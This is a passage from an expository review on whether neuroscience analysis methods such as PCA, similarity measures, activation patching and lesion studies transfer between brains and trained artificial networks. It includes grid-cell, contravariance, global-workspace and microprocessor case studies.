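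*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) adds training data to the list of ingredients and defends a more flexible approach. It follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions that scientists don't test directly and a belt of specific hypotheses that they do. When planets strayed from their predicted orbits, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet. Similarly, when a network fails to match a brain, researchers can change its objective or its data and try again. This is reasonable as long as the changes lead to new predictions that turn out to be right. But because the objective can change, the claim that the brain optimises something is too general to make any two results comparable, and researchers have to support the claim for a particular objective.

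### The dispute over grid cells

A dispute about navigation showed how much depends on the details of the objective. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a triangular grid. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements, and reported units with similar grids. This seemed a striking case of convergence, because no one had trained the networks to produce grids.

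In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained many networks on path integration while varying the choices that researchers make. Most learned the task, but few developed grid cells. Grids depended on how the researchers had encoded the position the network had to report, and only rather specific encodings produced them. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids came from these choices rather than from path integration itself.

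Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that an earlier mathematical theory predicted which conditions produce grids. In their assessment, grids appeared reliably where the theory predicted them and were missing where it predicted none.

Both positions imply that learning to path-integrate is not enough to produce grid cells. The theory in the reply explains when grid cells emerge, but the reply doesn't show that the brain meets the theory's conditions. That would take independent evidence about which signals the entorhinal cortex has to produce. Without it, a researcher who tries encodings until grids appear has used the brain's solution to choose the objective, so can't count the grids as a prediction.

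### One task, several mechanisms

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it, and biologists call this degeneracy. The standard example in neuroscience is a small circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the connection strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced almost the same rhythm.

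Different circuits can produce the same output because the effects of their connections combine. In a chain of two connections, the overall effect is the product of the weights, so weights of 2 and 3 multiply a signal by 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6. Someone who measured only the first connection in two animals with these weights would find a twofold difference, even though the outputs were the same. The crab simulations show that the rhythm alone does not determine the circuit, though they don't show how much real animals vary.

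*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on the same task with the same loss developed different internal structures for switching between rhythms. One feature, the relative independence of the units behind the slow theta rhythm, was mostly consistent across training runs. A researcher who analysed only one network could not have distinguished this feature from those that varied between runs.

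These examples involve simple tasks, so a defender of the contravariance principle can reply that we should expect their solutions to vary. Recognising objects in photographs is much harder, but even there the solutions can differ. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly called this a cat, while convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs more often called it an elephant. In ordinary photographs, a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so either cue gives the right answer, as with calories and sweetness in the rat's food.

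When the researchers trained a network on pictures with scrambled textures, it came to rely much more on shape. Later models have also moved towards the human preference for shape, and Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose shape nearly as often as people do. Texture bias therefore occurs with some combinations of data, size and training, not in artificial networks in general. These results don't show that scale produces human vision, since two systems can both prefer shape but extract it differently.

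### Recurrent networks trained on the same task

Whether two solutions count as the same depends on what the researcher compares. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of recurrent networks of several designs on simple tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the representations varied greatly between designs, enough to make measures such as CCA misleading, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same across all the designs.

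For example, two networks might each store four memories, one at the corners of the square from the earlier CKA example and the other at the corners of the stretched rectangle, which would make their similarity only 0.78. Each input pulse could still move both networks from the same memory to the same next memory, so maps of their transitions would be identical.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the contravariance principle directly. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: holding memories, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and path integration. For each setting, they trained 50 networks starting from different random weights and stopped at about the same loss. They made the tasks harder by adding independent inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay,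 or requiring a second output.

To compare dynamics, they fitted each network's activity with a linear rule A that predicts the next moment from the present one. The distance between two networks is then the difference between their rules after the best possible rotation C:

d = min |A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹|

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. The similarity of their representations, which the researchers measured with SVCCA, did not follow the pattern of the dynamics. Harder tasks therefore leave fewer solutions if "solution" means the way activity unfolds over time, but not if it means the wiring. If the same principle holds in animals, a harder task should not make their connections more alike.

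Larger networks were also more alike, in both their dynamics and their weights. This is probably because training tends to produce certain solutions among the many that exist. A shortage of solutions can't explain the similarity, because a large network can do anything a small one can if its extra units stay silent.

Two other studies also found different solutions to the same task. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions in networks that had identical training settings and gave the same outputs on the trained inputs. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for finding unusual solutions. The method trains one network, then trains another with a penalty whenever a linear map from the first network's activity can predict the second's,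 and so on. The later networks still performed standard tasks, but they kept information in continually changing patterns of activity, without fixed points. Some did better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions.

Fixed-point analysis works well on recurrent networks partly because ordinary training tends to produce networks with informative fixed points. A brain that learned the same task by other rules might have reached a solution that stores memories in another form, and a researcher who looked for them as fixed points would find none.

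### A proof for minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the principle into theorems. They distinguish weak similarity, in which a linear map turns one layer's representations into another's, from strong similarity, in which individual units match except for a change of scale. They first prove that, for hard tasks, weak similarity in two successive layers implies strong similarity in the earlier one.

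The reason is the nonlinearity. Suppose that, before the ReLU, one network has units x and y and another has units x + y and x − y. A linear map can turn either pair into the other. After the ReLU, weighted sums of the first network's units can bend only where x or y is zero, and those of the second only where x equals y or −y. A linear map can't move these bends, so it can no longer turn one pair into the other. If the next layers still match linearly, and every unit affects them, the individual units must already have matched before the ReLU.

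In the theorem, a task is hard for a layer if it forces many of the layer's units to make a nonlinear contribution. If the task needs at least m such units and the layer has d, then

share of matched units ≥ m/d

If a task needs 80 of a network's 100 units, at least 80% of the units must match between two such networks that solve it. If the task needs only 10, the minimum is 10%. A "hard" task here is one that requires many nonlinear units, which can't be inferred from how hard people find it, as with multiplying large numbers.

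A second result is that if two networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer, and are minimal in the sense that no unit's function is redundant, then their units must also match in earlier layers, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, and that the choice of similarity measure is "a bit moot".

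The theorems depend on conditions that brains may not meet. They concern networks built from layers of weighted sums and a smooth or ReLU nonlinearity, whereas a brain has spikes and feedback. They also require the network to be minimal, and nobody has established that brains are. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that saving energy would push brains in that direction, but animals also benefit from backups, such as the two halves of the mouse's motor cortex, which can restore each other's plans. Learning might also favour the rare exceptions to the theorems, although Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this.

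The claim about measures needs particular caution. Yamins and Nayebi explain that two networks can contain the same kinds of unit in different numbers, which doesn't affect linear regression but changes the distances that RSA compares. They cite work in which models' regression and RSA scores correlated at 0.73, and suggest that extra copies of units or uneven sampling of neurons might explain the disagreement. They describe ways to remove such copies from the comparison, but the conflicting rankings that Höfling and colleagues found remain a practical problem until researchers have applied these methods to real recordings.

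The advice to experimenters follows from the theory but doesn't depend on its strongest claims. Neuroscientists often simplify tasks to make results easier to interpret. If easy tasks permit many solutions, a network that learns the simplified task is poor evidence of how the animal's brain works, and a harder task with natural stimuli would be a better choice.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

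One can test whether two networks share a solution instead of arguing that they must. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require knowing the solution. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a variant of the first network should be no closer to it than the second network is.

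Each round of the test makes two such comparisons, one from each network's side. If s is the number of times that a network's own variant was closer, and n the number of rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Over 100 rounds, s would be about 100 for networks with the same algorithm, which gives a congruity of 1. If each network's own variants were always closer, s would be 200 and the congruity 0.

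Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. All 600 networks behaved nearly the same, so accuracy could not have separated them.

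They then tested language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models handle these sentences differently from GPT-2 models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

The convergence argument makes it plausible that the two systems reach similar solutions. The test could in principle settle whether they do, but it isn't ready to be used on brains. Sun and Toneva have used it only on artificial networks. It requires variants of each system, and to make them a researcher must be able to identify and change the parts the task doesn't involve. An experimenter could perhaps use different animals instead of variants, but would then be assuming that the animals share an algorithm.

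### The global workspace in language models

Global workspace theory tries to explain why people can talk and reason about only a little of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic. Language models and brains both have to combine intermediate results flexibly, so the study tests whether this shared demand has led to a similar organisation.

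The researchers began with words that the model could put into its output, now or later. For each layer they calculated how a small change in the activity h would affect the final layer, and averaged this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

This is the same kind of linear approximation that researchers use around a single input, but the averaging removes what is specific to one text. J and the model's output weights together give each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activity that a small number of these directions can account for.

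Three structural features of the J-space were consistent with a workspace. First, it had meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Second, its capacity was limited, since around 25 word directions were active at once and they explained less than 10% of the variance in activity. Third, the weights of later components read from these directions more broadly than from others, as one would expect if the model used them to broadcast information.

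Interventions gave stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. When they exchanged one concept for another using only the J-space part, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder scaled to the same size. Variance was again a poor guide to importance. Removing the most active word directions brought performance on two-step reasoning close to zero in the strongest version of the intervention, but barely affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

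Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, see many parallels. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they single out an experiment with a Spanish text. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model answered questions about the text's language as if it were French, but kept writing in Spanish. This resembles the human division between what people can report and what they do automatically.

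They also describe clear differences:

| | Workspace in the brain, according to the theory | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Physical basis | Neurons with long connections, most dense in areas such as the prefrontal cortex | Directions across ordinary units, which also carry other information |
| How information stays available | Recurrent loops | Successive layers of a single pass, and the text the model has produced |
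| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory | About 25 word directions, perhaps six separate ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-none, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus | Sharp in one experiment with ambiguous words |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the blend. From about the layer where the workspace begins, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache would like to see the same with images of gradually increasing contrast, and with two concepts competing to enter the workspace.

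In Marr's terms, the evidence supports a likeness in what the workspace does, and perhaps in part of the algorithm, but not in the implementation. Gurnee and colleagues say much the same, and take no position on whether the models have experiences. Some of the likeness comes from how they searched. They chose directions for their effect on later words, so we should expect a connection with verbal report, and the choice may also explain some of the broad connections to later components. The same directions also matter for silent reasoning, which is more informative because the choice didn't guarantee it.

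It is less clear that optimisation for a similar task explains the likeness. Dehaene and Naccache think the separation emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and people's reports and reasoning pass through whatever workspace they have. A model could acquire a similar organisation by learning to predict that text. Convergence under a shared demand would be easier to establish in a network that learned to plan without human text.

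Gurnee and colleagues also compared a measurement in a model with a theory about people, rather than applying the same method to both. Calculating J requires the slopes of the entire network, which nobody can obtain from a brain. The comparison can still be useful to neuroscientists. Dehaene and Naccache suggest using large recordings from the prefrontal cortex to check whether conscious contents share overlapping patterns, like those in the model, or whether each has its own neurons, as the original theory predicted.

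### Methods that depend on task optimisation

Most of the shared methods don't depend on task optimisation. PCA and decoding work the same way whatever process shaped the system. Ablation requires a task on which to measure the damage, but the system doesn't have to be optimal at that task, and the brain and the network can have different tasks. Task optimisation becomes necessary when researchers apply a conclusion about one system to the other.

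| Use of a method | What it requires of task optimisation |
|---|---|
| Tuning, PCA or decoding within one system | Nothing |
| Ablation within one system | A task on which to measure performance |
| A similarity score as a description | Nothing |
| A similarity score as evidence of a shared mechanism | A reason to think that few mechanisms could produce the score |
| A trained network as a stand-in for a brain | The same task, and solutions that agree in the respect under study |

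The phrase "in the respect under study" matters most when a network stands in for a brain. Evidence from recurrent networks suggests that researchers have better grounds for applying a pattern of dynamics to the brain than a pattern of connections, and better grounds for applying either if many separately trained networks share it. Even then, the brain may work differently, as the second possible mechanism behind Mante and colleagues' recordings illustrates.

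## Biological and experimental differences that stop a method from transferring

Researchers can run the same analysis on an animal's brain and a network trained on the animal's task, and compare the results, even if the two solve the task differently. But some methods can't be used on both because they require a property that only one system has, such as random variation between repeats of a stimulus, or access that researchers have to only one, such as a complete list of the weights. Researchers can sometimes supply what is missing, but the result then depends partly on what they supplied.

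### Spikes, cell types and chemical signals

Most of the shared methods treat activity as a continuous value, but neuroscientists often measure it by counting spikes, and the count varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. In many neurons, the variance of the count roughly equals its average. Suppose one neuron fires 5 spikes per trial on average and another fires 50, and neither responds to the stimuli. Their variances would be about 5 and 50, so PCA would give most weight to the second neuron because it fires more. Taking the square root of every count makes the variances nearly equal. Barrett and colleagues point to more thorough fixes, including dimensionality reduction methods that fit the statistics of spikes, tolerate missing data or combine several recordings.

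Most neurons also follow Dale's law, which means that a neuron either excites all the neurons it contacts or inhibits all of them. Artificial units generally don't, as Lindsay notes. This matters little for PCA or decoding, because a ReLU unit with outgoing weights of 2 and −3 is equivalent to two units with identical inputs, one with an outgoing weight of 2 and the other with −3. The difference matters more in experiments on cell types. A neuroscientist can silence the inhibitory neurons in an area without silencing the excitatory ones, but an ordinary artificial network has no separate inhibitory group. Some researchers have addressed this by training networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

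Brains also contain neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how strongly many neurons respond at once. Suppose a neuron's usual output is 4, neuromodulators multiply it by a factor g, and the next neuron fires when the result exceeds 5. The next neuron stays silent when g is 1 and fires when g is 1.5, even though no connection has changed. A tuning curve measured in one chemical state may therefore be misleading in another. Experimenters can partly correct for this by tracking signs of the animal's state, such as pupil size and running speed. Lindsay adds that neuroscientists sometimes explain a puzzling result by appealing to neuromodulation or to input from a region they didn't record. Researchers can't explain away a result like this in an artificial network, because they can record everything in it.

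### Noise correlations

To calculate a noise correlation, the experimenter subtracts each neuron's average response to a repeated stimulus from its response on each repeat, then correlates the remainders between neurons. If two neurons respond with (8, 5), (10, 7) and (12, 9) on three repeats, the remainders are (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the correlation is 1.

Shared noise limits how much a brain can gain from having many neurons. If N neurons each have noise with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

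(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

In the earlier example of 100 weakly tuned neurons, a decoder reached 84% accuracy when the noise was independent. If the noise had a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, the decoder would reach 62%, and adding more neurons would barely help.

Most artificial networks lack this noise. A chatbot's answers to the same question vary only because the program draws each token at random from the model's predictions. A researcher can add noise, but has to decide where. Suppose two units each receive private noise with variance p, and also noise with variance s from a shared source, through weights a and b that are each 1 or −1. Their correlation is then

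ab × s / (s + p)

Private noise alone gives a correlation of 0. Equal amounts of private and shared noise give 0.5 if the two weights have the same sign and −0.5 if they don't. The sign comes from the network, so it could be informative, but the researcher sets the size by choosing how much of each noise to add.

Adding the noise during training may be better, because the network would have to learn weights that work despite the noise. The correlations would then partly reflect what the network learned, though the researcher would still choose the amount of noise.

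### Oscillations and field potentials

When many neurons become active and fall quiet together, they produce a rhythm, and neuroscientists classify such rhythms by frequency. A purely feedforward network has no time course because each input produces one set of activity values. A recurrent network has successive steps, but a step has no fixed duration, so the frequency of a repeating pattern depends on how much time each step is taken to represent. A pattern that repeats every two steps has a frequency of 50 cycles per second if each step represents 10 milliseconds, but 10 cycles per second if each step represents 50 milliseconds.

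Researchers can repair this by building in more biology. Some rhythms arise because excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones, which then suppress them. In a very simple version, E and I are the activity of the two groups relative to their usual levels:

Eₜ₊₁ = −0.9·Iₜ
Iₜ₊₁ = 0.9·Eₜ

If E starts at 1 and I at 0, E takes the values 1, 0, −0.81, 0 and 0.66, a rhythm that gradually dies out. *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding* (2025) describes a far more detailed model, with cortical layers and three types of inhibitory neuron. As the model processed its input, rhythms emerged spontaneously and also faded over time. Oscillation analysis makes sense in such a model, but the findings apply to a network built to resemble cortex and don't carry over to an image classifier.

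A local field potential is a slowly changing voltage that an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue. It combines electrical currents from many neurons, and nearby currents count for more. In a simple approximation,

V = k(I₁/d₁ + I₂/d₂ + …)

where I is a current, d is its distance from the electrode and k is a constant. Artificial units have neither currents nor positions. A researcher could treat activity as current and arrange the units in space, but the arrangement would decide the answer. With activities of 1 and −1 at distances of 1 and 2, the sum in brackets is 0.5. If the units swap places it is −0.5. There is no obvious repair short of simulating the tissue itself.

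### Differences in access

In most respects, interpretability researchers have better access to networks than neuroscientists have to brains. Olah compares the two fields informally in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, where he admits that he knows little about neuroscience. He can record every unit and read every weight in a network, whereas a map of a brain's connections would not include their strengths. He also has fewer distinct units to study in convolutional networks, because all the copies of a unit share their weights. By his estimate, the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. He can also edit a network in ways that would be impossible in a brain. For example, some of his colleagues wrote a large part of a network from scratch and spliced it in.

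Different laboratories can study exactly the same network. Olah and his colleagues describe one unit in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone can check their claim on that unit. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, because electrodes have to come out, animals die and neurons change. Barrett and colleagues add that engineers know every example a network has seen and the learning process that set its weights. Engineers can also save a copy of the network at any stage of training and return to it later.

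Limited access to neurons affects some methods more than others. Some can't be used at all without full access, but decoding can. If a neuroscientist can decode a feature from 1% of an area's neurons, the area contains information about that feature. Failure to decode it is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in the other 99%.

### Designing stimuli without a gradient

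Activation maximisation changes an image x in the direction that raises a unit's response r fastest:

x ← x + η · ∂r/∂x

In an artificial network, one backward pass gives the slope for every pixel. Experimenters can't run a backward pass through an animal's brain, but they could change one pixel at a time and measure each effect. For an image with 10,000 pixels, at four images per second, a single step would take about 42 minutes, even without repeats to average out the noise.

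One solution is to search for images without using gradients. In the experiments in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a program proposed a batch of images, a macaque saw each one for 100 milliseconds, and the average firing rate of a neuron in its visual cortex served as the image's score. The program then used the scores to propose the next batch. It chose the inputs to a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, instead of setting the pixels directly. This makes the search easier but limits it to images that the generator can make. Two searches ran side by side with different generators, which helps show how much the result depends on the choice of generator.

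### Networks fitted to recordings

Another workaround is to fit an artificial network to the recordings and calculate the slopes in that network. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) describes the procedure. Experimenters record neurons' responses to natural images and train a network to predict those responses. They then use the network to create images that should excite particular neurons, and show the images to the animal to test the prediction.

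In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) predicted the activity of each recording site in macaque area V4 from the units of AlexNet, an image classifier, and used the predictions to design images for that site. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes the data as responses from three monkeys to 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, and to synthetic images. Some of the designed images pushed sites beyond the levels of activity that occur naturally. Others were meant to excite one site while keeping the others quiet. Control was imperfect but, according to Bashivan and colleagues, better than any achieved before. Pushing sites beyond their natural levels is good evidence for the model, because it had to predict responses outside the range it was fitted on.

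Experimenters also ran such a procedure on mice in 2019 and called it an "inception loop". They recorded more than 2,000 neurons in V1 of each of five mice as the animals saw 5,000 natural images. Overnight they trained a convolutional network and used it to generate, for each of 150 neurons per mouse, the image predicted to excite it most. Over the following days they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. Many of the images contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, whereas standard accounts of V1 predict that its neurons respond most to simple striped patches. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the network's image than to the best one from a linear model. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of them, and only 10 neurons responded significantly more strongly to the linear model's image.

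Olah doubts that an image designed in this way reveals what causes the real neuron to fire. Some of its content might excite only the artificial network. For instance, a neuron could respond to ears with a strength of 2e, where e is the amount of ear in the picture. If every training photograph contains as much fur f as ear, a network that computes e + f predicts the neuron's responses to those photographs perfectly. Under the limit e² + f² = 1, the image that maximizes the network's output contains 0.71 of each. The network predicts a response of 1.41 to this image, and the real neuron responds with the same strength, although the fur contributes nothing. An image of ears alone would expose the error, because the network would predict 1 and the neuron would respond with 2.

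*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports a test closer to what this example needs. The researchers used a fitted network to find images that differed from a neuron's most exciting image but should also excite it strongly. As controls, they changed the most exciting image by smaller amounts in random directions. In living mice, the controls produced only 55% as much activity as the images the network chose. The network therefore correctly identified some changes that the neurons tolerate. This makes Olah's worry less serious for these neurons, but does not establish that every part of an image is necessary.

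### A shared model of mouse visual cortex

Fitting a separate network to each animal requires a lot of recording time. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, reduced this time by sharing most of the network among animals. They trained one core network on more than 900 minutes of recordings in total, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts that handle the animal's viewpoint, its running and pupil size, and its individual neurons.

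They scored the predictions with a normalised correlation:

score = correlation between prediction and recording / highest correlation possible given the noise

With the shared core, the median score passed 0.65 for every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of training data, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also gave better predictions for stimuli unlike its training videos, such as flashing dots and drifting striped patches.

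Wang and colleagues then checked whether the network could replace the animal in a standard experiment. They measured the tuning of about 30,000 neurons from three mice, both in the animals and in the network. Among the 11% of neurons with the sharpest orientation tuning in the network, the two estimates of the preferred angle differed by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43% of the neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees.

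An accurate model of a neuron allows experiments too long to run on an animal. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used models of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to screen more than a million images for the ones that excited each neuron most and least. Showing a monkey that many images at four per second would take 69 hours without a break.

### Replacing activity with that from another input

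Activation patching, a method from interpretability research, replaces part of a system's activity with its activity for another input. This requires running the system twice from the same state and controlling the chosen units. Neuroscientists can make selected neurons fire with optogenetics, but the brain's state changes between trials and they control only a few of its neurons. Suppose the average activity of 100 neurons distinguishes two stimuli, and the next stage uses a threshold halfway between the two averages. Copying the activity for the second stimulus into 10 typical neurons moves the average only a tenth of the way towards the second stimulus's average, so the behaviour won't change even though it depends on those neurons.

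*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (Maghsoudi and Mishra, 2026) applied the technique to a network that decodes speech from brain recordings. The recordings came from one person with electrodes in the brain, who spoke sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them. Maghsoudi and Mishra gave the network a recording of imagined speech but inserted the activity the network had produced for the same sentence spoken aloud.

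Replacing a whole layer improved the decoded speech, but this was bound to happen because the later layers receive no other input and so produce the output for the spoken sentence. Replacing part of a layer is more informative. In the first layer, replacing selected groups of channels improved the output more than replacing random groups of the same size, so the useful information was concentrated in some channels. This finding is about the decoder and does not show which neurons distinguish spoken from imagined speech, because nobody changed any activity in the person's brain.

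### Reading the weights

The same wiring diagram can fit different computations. Suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1, it responds only when both inputs are on. With weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, it responds only when the first is on and the second is off. A researcher who knew only that both inputs connect to the unit could not tell which of these it computes.

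The MICrONS project mapped the wiring of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, covering about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the experimenters recorded how neurons in it responded to videos. Wang and colleagues fitted their shared model to these recordings, which gave each neuron 512 readout weights that summarise what it responds to. A simple classifier used those weights to identify which of 11 types a neuron belonged to, with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). Related studies used the weights to help predict which neurons connect to each other. The fitted weights therefore contain some information about anatomy, but they are not synaptic strengths, and nobody can read the cortex's algorithm from them as one might from the weights of an artificial network.

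| Method | What the system must have | What the researcher must be able to do | Main obstacle and possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, decoding, similarity analysis | Activity that varies with the input | Record many units | Noise and sparse samples in brains; use methods that allow for them |
| Noise correlations | Random variation between repeats | Repeat stimuli and record units together | No noise in most artificial networks; add it, ideally in training |
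| Oscillation analysis | Activity that unfolds in time | Record fast enough | No natural time scale in artificial networks; build in cell types and timing |
| Field potentials | Currents and positions in space | Place an electrode in tissue | No counterpart in artificial networks; simulate the tissue |
| Silencing one cell type | Distinct cell types | Target those cells | No cell types in most artificial networks; train networks that have them |
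| Gradient-based stimulus design | Responses that change smoothly with the input | Calculate slopes through the system | No slopes in brains; search without them or fit a network |
| Activation patching | The same state in two runs | Record and set the activity of chosen units | Partial control in brains; use a fitted network, which changes the question |
| Reading the weights | Weights that determine the computation | Know every weight | Wiring maps lack strengths; combine them with recordings |

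### What a stand-in can establish about the brain

Whether analysing a fitted network counts as analysing the brain depends on what the researcher wants to know. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson attributes much of the controversy over deep networks as models of the brain to differences in what people count as scientific progress. A researcher who wants to know which images excite a neuron can conveniently use the network to predict them, then check the prediction in the tissue. The checked result is a finding about the brain. Until then, the prediction's reliability depends on how well the network has performed on similar stimuli.

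Even the best models of the brain cover only part of the system. The mouse model's score of 0.65 means that it explains about 42% of the variance that a perfect model could. Wang and colleagues modelled only excitatory neurons in mice that watched passively. Most of their recordings captured about six frames per second, too slow to follow rhythms above roughly three cycles per second, so no analysis of their model could find the cortex's faster oscillations. Researchers may also leave out neurons that respond unreliably. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) starts from recordings of 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 but analyses only the 14,504 with reliable responses.

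Claims about the steps between stimulus and response need much more support. Wang and colleagues found that replacing three-dimensional convolutions, which combine neighbouring video frames, with two-dimensional ones lowered prediction accuracy by only 0.88%. Since two networks with different internal steps can predict the same neurons almost equally well, accuracy alone can't show which steps the cortex uses. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) nevertheless describes a network fitted to monkey V1 as representing the processing that makes the neurons fire.

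The risk is greatest when researchers silence units in a model instead of neurons in the animal. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings from many brain regions, treats models that predict neural activity as a way to test ideas about circuits. Suppose an unrecorded neuron C drives both A and B, which have no connection to each other. A model trained to predict B from A will succeed, and silencing A in the model will change its prediction for B, but silencing A in the animal would leave B unaffected. Only an experiment on the animal, or a recording that includes C, could reveal that A does not drive B.

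## Testing whether the methods give true answers

An experimenter can check in an animal whether one neuron drives another. Checking an analysis method as a whole is harder, because nobody has a complete account of a brain to compare the method's results with. Researchers can instead test the method on a machine that people understand completely.

### A microprocessor as the test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. This map was accurate enough to simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with no one playing.

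The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores for one number each. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead a researcher to this description.

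The first analysis used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. Some types made sense. One contained transistors that store information in time with the chip's clock, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal the cycle of fetching and executing instructions.

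To test lesions, the researchers locked each transistor in the "on" state and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Locking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The transistors in the last group carry out small steps of general operations such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Locking the transistors off instead might have produced a different list.

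Jonas and Kording measured tuning by treating each switch from off to on as a spike and comparing a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity differed between stages of the game.

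Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed they acted independently predicted the activity of the whole group very badly. Weak correlations can add up over many pairs, as they do for noise that neurons share. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with only simple switches.

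For dimensionality reduction, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes activity as a sum of a few components that are never negative. The paper compared six components with 25 known signals inside the chip. One component followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but explained little about how the chip computes. The paper also chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and it displayed the clearest matches, which makes the method look better than it would in routine use.

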